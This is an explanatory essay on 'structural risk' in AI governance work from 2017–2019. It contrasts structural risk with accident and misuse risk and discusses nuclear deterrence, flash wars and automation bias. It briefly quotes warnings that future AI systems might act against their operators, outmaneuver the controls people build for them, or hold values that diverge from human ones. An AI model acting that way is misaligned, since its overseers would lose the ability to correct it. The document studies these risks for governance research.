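# Structural Risk as a Third Kind of AI Risk in the Governance Agendas of 2017–2019

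## Accident risk, misuse risk and the field in 2017–2019

Structural risk is the risk of harm from artificial intelligence (AI) that arises from the incentives and environment in which people compete. Such harm can occur even when every machine works as designed and nobody intends harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) named the category in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an article for the national-security website Lawfare. Dafoe (2018) had earlier written of "systemic" risks in much the same sense in *AI Governance*, a research agenda. Both works added to the scheme most people in the field already used, which divided the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse.

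### A small field and its funders

In 2017 the subject did not yet have a settled name. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then moving from Yale to Oxford, told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, that insiders had historically called it "AI strategy" and that "AI governance" or "AI politics" would also work. His agenda used "AI governance", which he defined as the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI, meaning systems substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than those of 2018. Researchers in the companion field of AI safety ask technical questions about how to build AI, while governance researchers study the institutions in which people build and use it, including whether the builders have the time and the incentives to build it well.

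These people were looking much further ahead than those who use the phrase in current debates over, say, hiring software. Dafoe wrote for scholars and donors who cared most about extreme outcomes. Many of them belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. He warned that his focus on extreme risks did not imply that they were probable.

The main center for this work was the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research institute where the philosopher Nick Bostrom had written *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more capable than people. In the last quarter of 2017 the institute launched its Governance of AI Program, later called GovAI, with Bostrom and Dafoe as co-directors. Dafoe put its size at almost a dozen people, but its annual report for 2018 listed five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates,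 a stricter count. In the abstract of a Stanford talk, *Governing the AI Revolution*, Dafoe (2018) called scholarly attention to the subject negligible, while leaders of governments and firms were asking for advice.

Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization close to effective altruism. Good Ventures, a foundation that gave on its recommendation, lists a gift of £323,646 for Dafoe's research on the global politics of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy also awarded £13.3 million to the institute as a whole, intending part of it for keeping and attracting staff in the governance program. Other donors included the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute, but GovAI especially thanked Open Philanthropy in its report for 2019.

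The AI laboratories belonged to the same circle. Dario Amodei, then at Google Brain, was the first-named author of the 2016 paper that defined accident risk. By 2018 he was at OpenAI and had co-written the report that defined misuse risk with Dafoe and others. Dafoe thanks him in the agenda. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also thank OpenAI for its support. So the people who came to find the accident–misuse pair too narrow, some of whom had helped draw it up, treated the third category as an amendment to it.

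### Two cleaning robots

Accident risk is the risk of harm from an AI system behaving in ways its makers or users did not intend. The usual reference, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), defines accidents as unintended and harmful behavior that arises from poor design. Its running example is an imaginary office robot. If the designers reward the robot with points only for moving a box across a room, training strengthens whatever behavior raises its score. The robot will probably knock over a vase of water in its path if that is the quicker route, because avoiding the vase earns no points.

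Subtracting points for broken vases would not be enough, because the room also has sockets to short out and walls to damage, and nobody can list everything a robot ought to leave alone. The problem is the score itself, which researchers call the objective function. It is based on only one thing, so the rest of the room counts as if it had no value.

Amodei and colleagues sort such failures by the point at which the design went wrong:

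- The objective may be wrong, as with the vase, or as when a robot rewarded for seeing no mess switches off its own camera.
- The designers may know what they want but find it too costly to check often. A robot should throw out candy wrappers and keep lost phones, and it cannot ask about every object.
- The objective may be right and the learning may go badly. A robot that experiments with mopping might put a wet mop into an electrical outlet, and habits it picked up in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor.

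Nobody wants the damage in any of these cases, and the fix is a job for engineers. Amodei and colleagues say they strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but they set it aside as a different class of problem.

Misuse risk is the risk of harm from people using AI unethically, especially with malicious intent. The standard treatment is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), which followed a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, OpenAI and Open Philanthropy. They define malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. They argue that AI can lower the cost of attacks that need skilled labor. A fraudulent email written to fool one particular person, for example, is expensive to repeat. If software can do the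 research and the writing, more people can afford such attacks and can aim them at far more targets.

One of their scenarios also involves a cleaning robot. A mock incident report describes a robot of the same make as those used by a ministry in Berlin. It enters the ministry's underground parking lot at night, waits for two of the building's own robots to pass and follows them into the service elevator. On the day of the attack, it picks up litter and sweeps corridors until it recognizes the finance minister, then drives straight at her and a bomb inside it goes off. The investigators trace the robot to a shop in Potsdam, where someone had paid in cash, but they cannot identify the buyer. The robot does what the person who sent it wanted, without malfunctioning, so the remedies have to start with who can buy or alter such robots and who can find out afterward.

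Brundage and colleagues consider only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, and only cases in which someone deploys or compromises an AI system to undermine someone else's security. They explicitly exclude "indirect threats to security", such as any that mass unemployment might pose. They also exclude threats that come from the interaction of actors who are not malicious, such as a "race to the bottom" on safety between competing groups, or conflicts that spiral out of control because autonomous weapons keep getting faster. They call such threats real, important and urgent, and leave them for further study. Dafoe was the seventh listed author, and version 1.0 of his agenda followed six months later.

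### Why two kinds seemed enough

In February 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe called the division of AI risks into misuse and accidents a prevailing approach in the field. The two categories were convenient, but the boundary between them was still somewhat unclear. Brundage and colleagues at one point describe algorithmic bias as an unintentional form of misuse, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe it as accidental.

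The distinction between accident and misuse cleared up a common confusion. Newcomers who heard about "AI risk" tended to confuse a machine that turns evil with an evil person using a machine. Asking whether anyone wanted the harm separates the two. The word "accident" also made the risk from machines themselves sound less like science fiction. Amodei and colleagues complained that public discussion dwelt on extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with the wrong goal, and that this led to needlessly speculative argument. They thought it more productive to discuss practical faults in current methods. Every engineering discipline has accidents, and a researcher could work on preventing them without holding any view about superintelligence.

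Each category of risk also had its own experts and remedies. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe the field, those who worried about misuse looked to experts in biotechnology and other dual-use fields, whose results can serve good or harmful ends. Their proposed remedies included reviewing research before publication and limiting who can obtain powerful tools. Brundage and colleagues also wanted to borrow from computer security, for example by having friendly teams attack a system to find its weak points. Those who worried about accidents looked to machine-learning scientists, and wanted systems whose workings people can inspect (interpretability) and that do not fail catastrophically when circumstances change (robustness).

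In 2016 Holden Karnofsky explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* why the funder Open Philanthropy was making AI a priority. He similarly divided the dangers into misuse risks, accident risks and "other risks", which covered harm from the widespread use of AI not caused by any particular accident or misuse. His example was automation that worsens inequality and people's prospects of work. He expected to give such harm less attention because he thought it would probably develop gradually and leave time to respond, was less likely to become a global catastrophe, and was somewhat less neglected. He called this judgment tentative. His reasons are decent ones for automation but apply much less well to a crisis between nuclear powers. Karnofsky discusses competition under accident risks, because institutions that race to deploy powerful systems may not take enough precautions.

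A year later his colleague Daniel Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, gave far more space to what he called strategic risks, which come from how governments and companies react to the prospect of very powerful AI. Machine-learning departments already had people with the skills for technical work, so a funder could pay professors and their students. But Dewey knew of no academic field that had the people for strategic work, and he said Open Philanthropy was not really sure how to build one. This probably did as much as any argument to keep the simpler division in place, since a category without an academic discipline has few people to advocate for it.

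### Obedient machines and lost control

A controllable, or intent-aligned, AI system does what its operator intends. Dewey describes the opposite condition, misalignment, as one in which people cannot get AI systems to reliably pursue the objectives their operators have in mind. A controllable system can still do harm, as in the example of the robot with the bomb, which does what its operator intends. The robot that breaks the vase is not controllable, at least until its designers correct the score, because its operator did not intend the damage.

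Even a perfectly controllable system can hurt people who have no say over it. An externality is a harm or benefit to people other than those who caused it, such as smoke from a factory. Amodei and colleagues had applied this idea on a small scale. They wrote that robots should avoid side effects because side effects are a proxy for negative externalities, and that a side effect everyone likes need not be prevented. Dafoe applied the idea to catastrophe. He regards the gravest risks from AI as negative externalities that are especially hard to manage, since they may be extreme and hard to predict and will cross borders and generations. Even with good engineering, a developer who would bear only a small part of such a loss has too little reason to prevent it.

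Competition can make this worse. In Dafoe's account, a race dynamic arises where the gains from relative advantage are large, so rivals give up other things they value to get ahead. Suppose two laboratories could each spend another six months on tests. If the one that finishes second still earns nearly as much as the winner, neither loses much by delaying. But if the winner takes almost everything, even a laboratory that isn't reckless has a reason to cut the tests short, and that reason grows if it expects the other to do the same.

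These terms separate two meanings of "losing control" of AI. One is loss of control over a system, in which an AI system acts against its operator's intentions and the operator cannot correct it. Amodei and colleagues warned of this when they wrote that machines in charge of industrial processes could do harm that people cannot necessarily correct or oversee. Dafoe did too when he wrote that future systems might outmaneuver the controls people build for them.

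Humans can lose control over events, meaning their collective influence over the economy, the state or the future, even while every AI system obeys its operator. Dafoe gave Wiblin and Harris the example of autonomous weapons. Authoritarian governments have fallen because soldiers would not fire on citizens, but a ruler whose autonomous weapons obeyed every order would no longer depend on soldiers. This loss of control might also happen without a tyrant. Firms and ministries might hand one decision after another to software because their rivals had done so, until people had little say over the result, even though someone still commanded every program.

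Better engineering can restore control over a system, but it does much less to restore control over events. It might even speed the loss of control over events, since people will hand more decisions to machines they trust.

Some cases are hard to classify as either accident or misuse. In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, automated trading programs made some 20,000 erroneous trades, and US financial markets suddenly lost about a trillion dollars in value. Automatic safeguards stopped the fall before any person stepped in. Dafoe discusses the crash among accidents, as an example of what fast and tightly connected systems can do. But it arose from many programs interacting, and it is not obvious which operator had lost control of which program.

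## How the third category was defined

Dafoe drafted the agenda in July 2017 and published version 1.0 in August 2018. In its chapter on AI safety, he lists "AI systemic risks" alongside accident risks but spends only two sentences on them. The term might have better suited the flash crash, which he discusses two pages earlier. Less than six months after version 1.0 appeared, Zwetsloot and Dafoe devoted a whole article to the idea and renamed it "structural" risk.

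### From "systemic" to "structural"

Dafoe defines accident risks as the risks of undesired outcomes from a particular, intentionally designed AI system. Systemic risks are the risks of undesired outcomes that can emerge from "a system of competing and cooperating agents" and that new forms of AI can amplify. Some of these outcomes may be very traditional, such as inadvertent nuclear war. AI could make such a war more likely by changing what rival states can do to each other before they have had time to understand the change or build norms and institutions that compensate for it.

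The topics predate the term "structural risk." In a talk in Boston, Dafoe (2017) divided the work into AI safety and AI strategy, with strategy covering arms races, the military balance, national economies and the governance of AI. He linked the two by conjecturing that developers may find it fairly easy to check that a machine has the right values if they have enough time, and almost impossible if they don't, so the sort of world they work in matters. In slides for a later talk to machine-learning researchers, he gave mass labor displacement, AI oligopolies and nuclear stability separate headings and grouped "Accident/Emergent/Other Risks" at the bottom.

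He already had a list of worries that mostly did not depend on a malfunction. In the agenda he added the claim that some of them come from many actors responding to one another. He had not settled on a word for these risks, and in the next paragraph he writes of "accident, misuse, and emergent risks".

The word "agents" is also ambiguous. Political scientists use it for people, firms and states, while computer scientists use it for programs that act on their own. The flash crash is a clear case of systemic risk if trading programs count as agents, but is harder to classify if they don't. Dafoe's only example concerns states, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe later write of the environment in which "people interact and compete", so they probably had human actors in mind.

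Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own definition is broader. Someone who takes the structural perspective considers how people might misuse a technology or how it might fail, and also how it changes the wider environment in disruptive or harmful ways. The term "structure" comes from the social sciences, where it means the situation people are in, as opposed to "agency", which is what particular people do in that situation. They never mention the earlier name, "systemic risk". The new name at least avoids confusion, since a "system" in this field usually means a piece of software. Later risk lists and laws have also used "systemic risk" in other senses.

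The 2019 definition also differs in content. In the 2018 nuclear example, the danger arises because AI changes the situation faster than governments can adapt, so it should shrink once they have adapted. The 2019 definition does not require rapid change, so a structural risk can last as long as the incentives behind it, even if the technology stops advancing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also consider how competition affects the way people build AI, which the two sentences from 2018 leave out, and they offer a way to tell structural risks from accidents and misuse.

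### The last link and the steep slope

Most harms have a long chain of causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe begin by arguing that people who think in terms of misuse and accidents tend to look only at the last cause, either the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in an unintended way. These people therefore aim their remedies at the last cause too. They write ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrict obviously dangerous technology, and punish offenders to deter others. They pay less attention to the earlier causes, where there may be more opportunities to prevent the harm.

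The complaint is a little unfair to the work on misuse, since reviews of research before publication take place long before any attack. But a reviewer who holds back a paper is still trying to keep a tool from someone who would misuse it. The complaint is stronger where it says that both approaches focus on correcting somebody.

The next step in the argument is that technology can create risk by changing people's incentives. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give a list of questions for spotting this:

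- Does the technology make defensive actions hard to tell from offensive ones?
- Could it spread easily to people who would use it for harm?
- Does it add to uncertainty or misunderstanding?
- Does it let someone gain privately at the public's expense, or gain performance at the expense of safety?
- Does it make a competition look more like one in which the winner takes everything?

If the answer to any of these is yes, sensible people may have a reason to do dangerous things. A government might break into a rival's computer network only to get early warning of an attack. This looks much like preparation for an attack, and the rival may respond accordingly, even if neither side is malicious or incompetent.

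Zwetsloot and Dafoe then distinguish the perspectives by asking whether changing one agent's behavior would have made harm much less likely. In a misuse case, it could have if the malicious person had had different motives, incentives or access to the technology. In an accident, it could have if the engineer had been more patient, competent or cautious. But they assume that there are also many structural situations, in which changing one agent's behavior would have left the level of risk about the same.

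Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention climate change, segregation and war as bad outcomes that can come about without anyone wanting them. In the case of climate change, one driver who gives up the car makes no measurable difference, though the difference would be large if every driver did so.

They also compare structural risk to an avalanche. A skier may set one off, but on a steep slope loaded with snow, another skier or a gust of wind would probably have done the same before long. They suggest it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. The skier represents the immediate cause, and the slope represents the incentives. The comparison fits less well because nobody makes a mountainside steep, while governments and firms create the competitions they are in and can sometimes see that they are doing so.

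### The one-agent test on three cases

The test is easiest to judge on particular cases, such as phishing. Suppose a fraudster uses AI to write ten thousand personalized emails to a bank's customers. Arresting the fraudster beforehand would prevent those emails, so this is misuse. The answer is different for phishing in general. If thousands of people can afford the same software, one arrest hardly changes the number of fraudulent emails that customers receive. The easy spread of the tool is then part of the problem, and is one of the features on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's list.

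Suppose a self-driving car hits a pedestrian in a dark coat because its vision system mistook the pedestrian for a shadow. The crash is an accident, because a more careful engineer would have trained the software on more pictures taken at night, and the car would have stopped. The category is less clear if the company was in a hurry and any engineer in that job would have faced the same deadline. Zwetsloot and Dafoe raise this difficulty with a real case, a fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018.

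Zwetsloot and Dafoe designed the category of structural risk for cases like an arms race, in which several states could each give their weapons more autonomy so that they can react faster than an enemy. If one state stops, the others carry on, and the state that stopped is more exposed. The risk of war stays about the same, and might rise if a rival sees an opportunity.

The test works less well with only two states, because the race ends if either one stops. That restraint might not last, though, since the next government would have the same reasons for fear. To call a two-state race structural, one has to imagine replacing the leaders while leaving their incentives unchanged. This is not the same as changing what the state does, and the phrase "a change in one agent's behavior" could mean either.

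The test is also too broad on its own. Imagine twenty laboratories, each with an independent 5 percent chance per year of releasing a disastrous system. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If one laboratory becomes perfectly safe, the chance falls only to 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62 percent. Changing one laboratory barely reduces the risk, yet the laboratories might simply be careless and pay no attention to one another. Any harm with enough independent contributors would pass the test. So the definition also has to require that the risk comes from the incentives and environment in which the actors compete.

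Even then, whether a risk counts as misuse or structural depends on how broadly one defines the case. Phishing is misuse to a detective looking for the sender of one email, but a minister asking why phishing is so common has better reason to treat it as structural.

### The railways of 1914

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the European railways before the First World War to show that a technology can do great harm even when it works as intended and nobody misuses it. Armies relied on trains to reach the front, and the schedules interlocked, so governments had to decide quickly and could not easily call up only part of an army or stop partway through. On an interpretation that Zwetsloot and Dafoe call prominent, this helped cause and widen the war, even though many of the decisions behind it were defensive.

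The best-known version of this account comes from the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who wrote in the 1960s that railway timetables had imposed the war on Europe's statesmen. Marc Trachtenberg later challenged it in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (winter 1990–91), arguing that the political leaders understood that general mobilization would mean war and had not lost control to their generals' plans when they ordered it.

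The Russian decision can support either view. On July 29 Tsar Nicholas II called off a general mobilization he had already approved, so he was evidently able to stop it. The next day his advisers persuaded him to order it after all, partly because a partial mobilization would have disrupted the plans for a general one. The mobilization schedules had therefore helped give him a strong reason not to stop halfway.

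If Trachtenberg is right, the one-agent test may not count the 1914 war as structural, because a different decision in St. Petersburg, Vienna or Berlin might have prevented the war or at least kept it smaller. The timetables would then have affected the pace of the crisis more than its outcome. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that scholars still debate how much the railways mattered, and they claim only that a technology could have such effects. The example supports that claim, but it is weak evidence that a structural cause like this has ever been decisive, and their nuclear example is hypothetical. The best-documented case in the article is the Uber crash, in which a car killed someone and the structural part is what led the engineers to take the risk.

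### Two directions of cause

The Uber case differs from the railway case in the direction of influence. Zwetsloot and Dafoe look first at how AI affects structure, meaning how it might change politics, society or the economy so that decision-makers feel pressure to make costly or risky choices. Their main example is nuclear deterrence. A war that came about this way might be fought without any AI, but AI would still have raised the risk of it. They also mention labor displacement, monopolistic markets and the loss of privacy. They acknowledge that some of these harms might be deliberate in particular cases. A government can destroy its citizens' privacy on purpose, for example.

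They then look at how structure affects AI. Existing markets, career pressures and rivalries can cause harms that at first look like ordinary accidents or misuse. Effects in the two directions can reinforce each other, since states that fear falling behind may rush to build weapons, and if those weapons are unreliable, their rivals have more to fear.

When AI changes the structure, the resulting harm may be neither an accident nor misuse, such as a war between two frightened governments whose AI systems all worked properly. When the structure affects AI, the harm may still be an accident, but structural analysis identifies an earlier cause, so the same event can be described in both ways. This is presumably why Zwetsloot and Dafoe speak of a "perspective" that should complement the other two, and why Dafoe had called the systemic view a "framing" in 2018. Whether structural risk is also a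 separate category of risk became a matter of dispute.

### Four catastrophes

Near the beginning of the agenda, long before he introduces systemic risk, Dafoe lists four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI:

- robust totalitarianism, in which lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and sensors everywhere shift power from the public to elites, and above all to leaders;
- war between great powers, which might be preventive, inadvertent or simply too fast for people to manage;
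- superhuman AI systems whose values do not fully match human ones, which could lead to human extinction or some other permanent loss;
- value erosion, the gradual sacrifice of what actors care about because competition rewards those who sacrifice it.

Only value erosion fits neatly in the structural category. Totalitarianism looks like misuse, because a ruler who uses AI to crush opponents is using it unethically, but by the one-agent test it is also partly structural. Dafoe expects AI to make democracies more vulnerable to capture, and if one aspiring dictator retires, the next has the same tools and the public is no stronger.

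War can also fall under more than one category. A government starts a preventive war deliberately, but it may do so because AI has given its rival a growing advantage or made striking first more tempting. An inadvertent war might begin with misunderstandings between cautious people or with an accident, such as a false alarm from faulty software. Misaligned AI is an accident risk by definition, but Dafoe thinks the risk is probably much greater if laboratories and countries are racing.

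The mismatch arises because Dafoe sorted his list mainly by outcome, whereas accident, misuse and structure are categories of cause, and one outcome can have several causes. He also separates totalitarianism, war and misaligned AI, which he calls "acute" risks, from value erosion, which he introduces as something that could happen even if humanity escapes them.

We can learn more about the question of human control from the list than from the categories. If every AI system were controllable, the danger from misaligned AI would be much smaller, and there might be fewer inadvertent wars. The risks of value erosion and preventive war would remain, and a totalitarian state would have more reliable machines.

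### What other organizations put outside the pair

Like Dafoe, Karnofsky was concerned about harms that were neither accidents nor misuse. He called them "other risks" and did not expect them to become catastrophic. His organization, however, describes "harmful societal effects" alongside misuse and accidents on one of its pages, and says that risks from these sources could plausibly reach a catastrophic level.

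DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, opened an ethics research unit in October 2017. In *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, Legassick and Harding (2017) began from the premise that all uses of AI should remain under "meaningful human control". The news site Tom's Hardware, in *DeepMind Will Research How To Keep AI Under Control, For Society's Benefit*, listed economic impact, governance and unintended consequences as separate challenges on the unit's agenda. Nick_Robinson, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that DeepMind's own page had a heading for "AI risk" and divided it into misuse and unintended consequences. If so, DeepMind kept the two existing categories of risk, added no third, and treated the economy as a different sort of ethical problem.

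OpenAI's 2018 charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for adequate safety precautions, and it promised to avoid uses of AI that would "unduly concentrate power".

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, approached the subject from defense policy. Its *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2018) separates direct uses of AI, in cyberattacks or on the battlefield, from broader economic and social changes that could affect international security. In a primer from the same summer, CNAS (2018) called these changes "indirect effects". Brundage and colleagues had used nearly the same term for what they excluded from their report on malicious use.

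The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with emerging technologies, held a strategy meeting on AGI in 2018. Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues discuss races between countries and between companies at length in the resulting white paper, *Artificial General Intelligence*. They also warn of war and of a totalitarian agency that could control the world.

| Source | Worries outside accident and misuse | Where they appear |
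|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, for Open Philanthropy (2016) | Automation, inequality, worse prospects of work | "Other risks" |
| DeepMind's ethics unit (2017), as described by Tom's Hardware | Economic impact, governance and accountability | Separate ethical challenges |
| OpenAI, in its charter (2018) | A race that leaves no time for safety, concentrated power | Statements of principle, with no category of risk |
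| CNAS (2018) | Economic and social changes that affect international security | "Indirect effects" |
| Duettmann and colleagues (2018) | Races toward AGI, war, totalitarian government | Separate topics, with no common name |

Most of these organizations sorted their concerns by subject, as Dafoe had done in his slides. Karnofsky had a category for the remaining concerns, but he described it mainly by what it excluded. None of the five explained why lost jobs and a race between laboratories might belong together. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's explanation was that in both cases people respond sensibly to incentives, and the result is bad for everyone, or at least for many. This explanation is so general that it covers both unemployment and nuclear war, which have little else in common.

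The white paper from the Foresight meeting comes closest to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's reasoning. Duettmann and colleagues argue that as one developer gets close to AGI, its rivals have a growing incentive to stop it, "potentially at all costs", because whoever controls the system might gain immense power. Even a suspicion that a developer is close could create this incentive. The developer might sincerely intend to benefit everyone but would have great difficulty proving this to rivals with different values. Good conduct by the leading developer would therefore not remove the danger, and the one-agent test is meant to detect dangers of this kind. Jade Leung and Ben Garfinkel of the Future of Humanity Institute both attended the meeting, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe later thanked them for contributing to their ideas.

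## How AI could destabilize rivalry between states

Nuclear deterrence is the clearest example of structural risk in the early agendas. A state deters a nuclear attack by convincing its rivals that it could still retaliate afterward. This requires a second-strike capability, meaning weapons that would survive a surprise attack. Missiles in fixed silos became vulnerable as warheads grew more accurate, so the major powers came to rely on submarines and mobile launchers, which are hard to find.

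Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how AI might undermine nuclear deterrence. Satellites, drones and undersea sensors collect more data than human analysts can examine, and software could search all of it for signs of a launcher or submarine. If one state could track most of its rival's weapons, the rival could no longer be sure it could retaliate. In a crisis, the rival would have a reason to escalate before it lost its weapons, even if it wanted only to defend itself.

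AI could destabilize rivalry between states even if nobody misuses an AI system and no system malfunctions or takes part in the fighting. Lohn and Geist (2018) likewise warned in their Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, that AI could make nuclear war more likely without directly controlling a nuclear weapon.

Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that the danger might not require better AI, because the AI of 2018, combined with more sensors, might be enough to reveal most missile submarines and mobile missiles. Hypersonic missiles would increase the danger by leaving leaders less time to decide whether to retaliate.

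### When striking first begins to pay

Some invented numbers illustrate the incentive to strike first. Suppose two hostile states are in a crisis. One government expects to lose 100 if its rival strikes first. It expects to lose 60 if it strikes first, because the rival would retaliate with its surviving weapons. If neither state attacks, the government loses nothing.

Let *p* be the government's estimate of the chance that the rival will attack. The government's expected loss is 100*p* if it waits and 60 if it strikes first, so striking first is better only if *p* is above 60 percent.

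Suppose that better tracking would let the government destroy most of the rival's launchers. Retaliation would be weaker, and the government would lose only 20 by striking first, so the threshold would fall to 20 percent. A government that puts the chance of attack at 30 percent would now strike instead of waiting, although its opinion of the rival has not changed.

The rival can also work out that its launchers are easier to find and that the other government now needs much less provocation, so it has reason to raise its own estimate of *p*. If both states have good tracking, each state's fear increases the other's, and two governments that both prefer peace could end up at war.

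This simple model leaves out a great deal:

- It treats *p* as a fixed number, although *p* depends on what each government thinks the other is thinking.
- The government in the example knows how well its strike would work. A real one would be guessing.
- Leaders may dread starting a nuclear war for reasons that a comparison of losses does not capture.
- There are only two choices. A frightened state could also negotiate, build more missiles, move the ones it has, put its forces on alert or let field commanders decide when to launch.

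Most of the factors left out of the calculation make war less likely. The exceptions are putting forces on alert and delegating launch authority, which make a disarming strike harder but also create more ways for a war to start by mistake.

### Whether anyone could find all the missiles

The example depends on striking first becoming much less harmful to the attacker, and specialists disagree about whether AI could bring that about. RAND, an American research organization, held three workshops on AI and nuclear security in May and June 2017, each with 15 to 19 participants. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports that the participants, looking ahead to 2040, thought AI could severely weaken nuclear stability but did not agree on how or why.

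At the second workshop, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could let states track and target each other's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included an expert on neural networks that learn to produce realistic fakes, disagreed. It expected states to use such methods to hide their launchers from an enemy's software.

Finding a launcher is also not enough to destroy it, because it can drive away while the warhead is in flight. In RAND's calculations, an attacker whose missiles took ten minutes to arrive would need three 475-kiloton warheads, or five 100-kiloton ones, to cover a single launcher. One or two cruise missiles fired from nearby could do the same. The attacker would therefore have to base forces close to the launchers, and the other state would probably notice and be extremely alarmed.

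Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, are even more skeptical, especially about submarines. An attacker would have to detect, identify and follow each submarine until a weapon arrived, and do this for the whole fleet at almost the same moment. Cheap underwater drones have short-range sensors and small batteries, and can exchange data only slowly and over short distances. The defender can also use decoys, jam the drones' signals or destroy the drones.

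The size of the arsenal matters as much as the accuracy of the attack. If a state had 100 launchers and an attacker had a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, five would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. One surviving weapon could destroy a city, so Horowitz and colleagues think even a low chance of retaliation might deter an attack. If they are right, the loss from striking first would stay much closer to 60 than to 20.

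This is a good argument about what AI could do, but governments may not believe it. Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system only has to look capable to be destabilizing, and that one that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that works. Horowitz and colleagues accept that a state that wrongly believes its missiles are vulnerable might still raise its alert level or delegate launch authority.

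Russia's case suggests that fear of a capability can make a state's forces more dangerous long before anyone has the capability. Russia had once planned to give up its large silo-based missiles with multiple warheads, but according to Geist and Lohn, it seems to have invested in them again out of anxiety about American threats to its mobile missiles. Silos are easy targets, so Russia would be under pressure to launch these missiles while an attack was still under way. Russia's anxiety about its mobile missiles had some basis. In the late 1980s, an American research project tried to use the AI of the time to plan strikes on Soviet mobile launchers.

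### Ways AI might steady deterrence

Geist and Lohn suggest that AI could also make warning systems more reliable, which might make false alarms less likely. In a false alarm in 1983, a Soviet system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought the odds of a real attack were about even, but he correctly reported a malfunction.

They add that better intelligence would make it harder to prepare an attack in secret. A state that could see such preparations might feel safe with fewer weapons, which would give its rival less to fear. But they say this would work only if the rivals had similar access to good intelligence, benign intentions, and justified confidence in the system. Workshop participants expected the greatest danger just after a new capability arrived, before anyone understood its faults.

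Horowitz and colleagues also see benefits in automation, including more time for leaders to decide, but they worry about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgment. In 2003, American crews operating Patriot air-defense missiles shot down two friendly aircraft because they believed incorrect signals from their automated radar. People made the final decision to fire in both cases. An automated nuclear warning system would be even harder to judge, since a long record of accuracy in peacetime would be weak evidence of how it would perform in a crisis. Horowitz and colleagues leave open whether automation will help or harm nuclear stability overall, but they consider the potential risks large.

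The riskiest kinds of automation will probably appeal most to states that fear their second-strike forces could be destroyed. The Soviet Union reportedly considered a "Dead Hand" system that would launch its surviving missiles automatically if it lost contact with the political leadership, but seems to have chosen a version that kept a person in the chain of command. Structural risk can therefore lead to accidents when a state that feels exposed automates more of its retaliation, leaving fewer people to catch a false alarm.

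*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) also considers whether to automate nuclear retaliation. Supporters argue that an enemy would then gain nothing by destroying a country's leaders and communications. Lowther and McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need such a system, but *Out of the Loop Again* finds very few scholars in favor of automating nuclear use. Opponents point partly to the false alarms of the Cold War and to the scare of 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise. This history strengthens the early worry about machines in the chain of command, but it is not evidence about whether AI can find submarines.

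### Flash wars

Conventional weapons could also start a nuclear crisis if they act too fast for people to follow. Writers on autonomous weapons call this a "flash war", after the stock market's flash crash of 2010. When one trading program's sale lowers the price, other programs sell in response. Each program may be following its instructions, but the selling can spread faster than any trader can react. Something similar could happen at a disputed border if one side's drones turned sharply to avoid a collision, the other side's software classified the turn as an attack, and both sides' systems opened fire.

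Horowitz and colleagues trace this danger to tight coupling, an engineering term for systems in which one event leads directly to the next, with little time for anyone to step in. They mention Chinese scholars who imagine a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat moves faster than humans can make decisions. A government that feared losing a war within hours might threaten to use nuclear weapons, or use them, while it still could.

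Competition could push states to adopt such weapons even if they would rather keep people in charge. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought his country would adopt them only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". Horowitz and colleagues note that fast automatic reactions can strengthen a state's deterrence and give its leaders more time. That extra time may disappear if the rival state has them too.

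A flash war would be harder to stop or reverse than the 2010 stock market crash, when automatic safeguards paused trading and the exchanges later canceled many of the trades. No outside authority can pause two armies, and the destruction can't be undone. But a government can forbid its machines to fire without permission, which is easier before a war than during one. Horowitz and colleagues expect officials to be more cautious about automating nuclear weapons than conventional ones, so a flash war would probably start with conventional weapons.

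### Shifts in the balance of power

A state that is losing a conventional war may turn to nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. NATO faced larger Soviet-bloc armies in the 1950s, and the United States planned to use nuclear weapons to make up the difference. Horowitz and colleagues fear that swarms of autonomous weapons could now put Russia or another nuclear power in the weaker position. But they also consider that weaker states might catch up and depend less on their nuclear weapons, because most progress in AI and robotics comes from commercial firms and spreads quickly.

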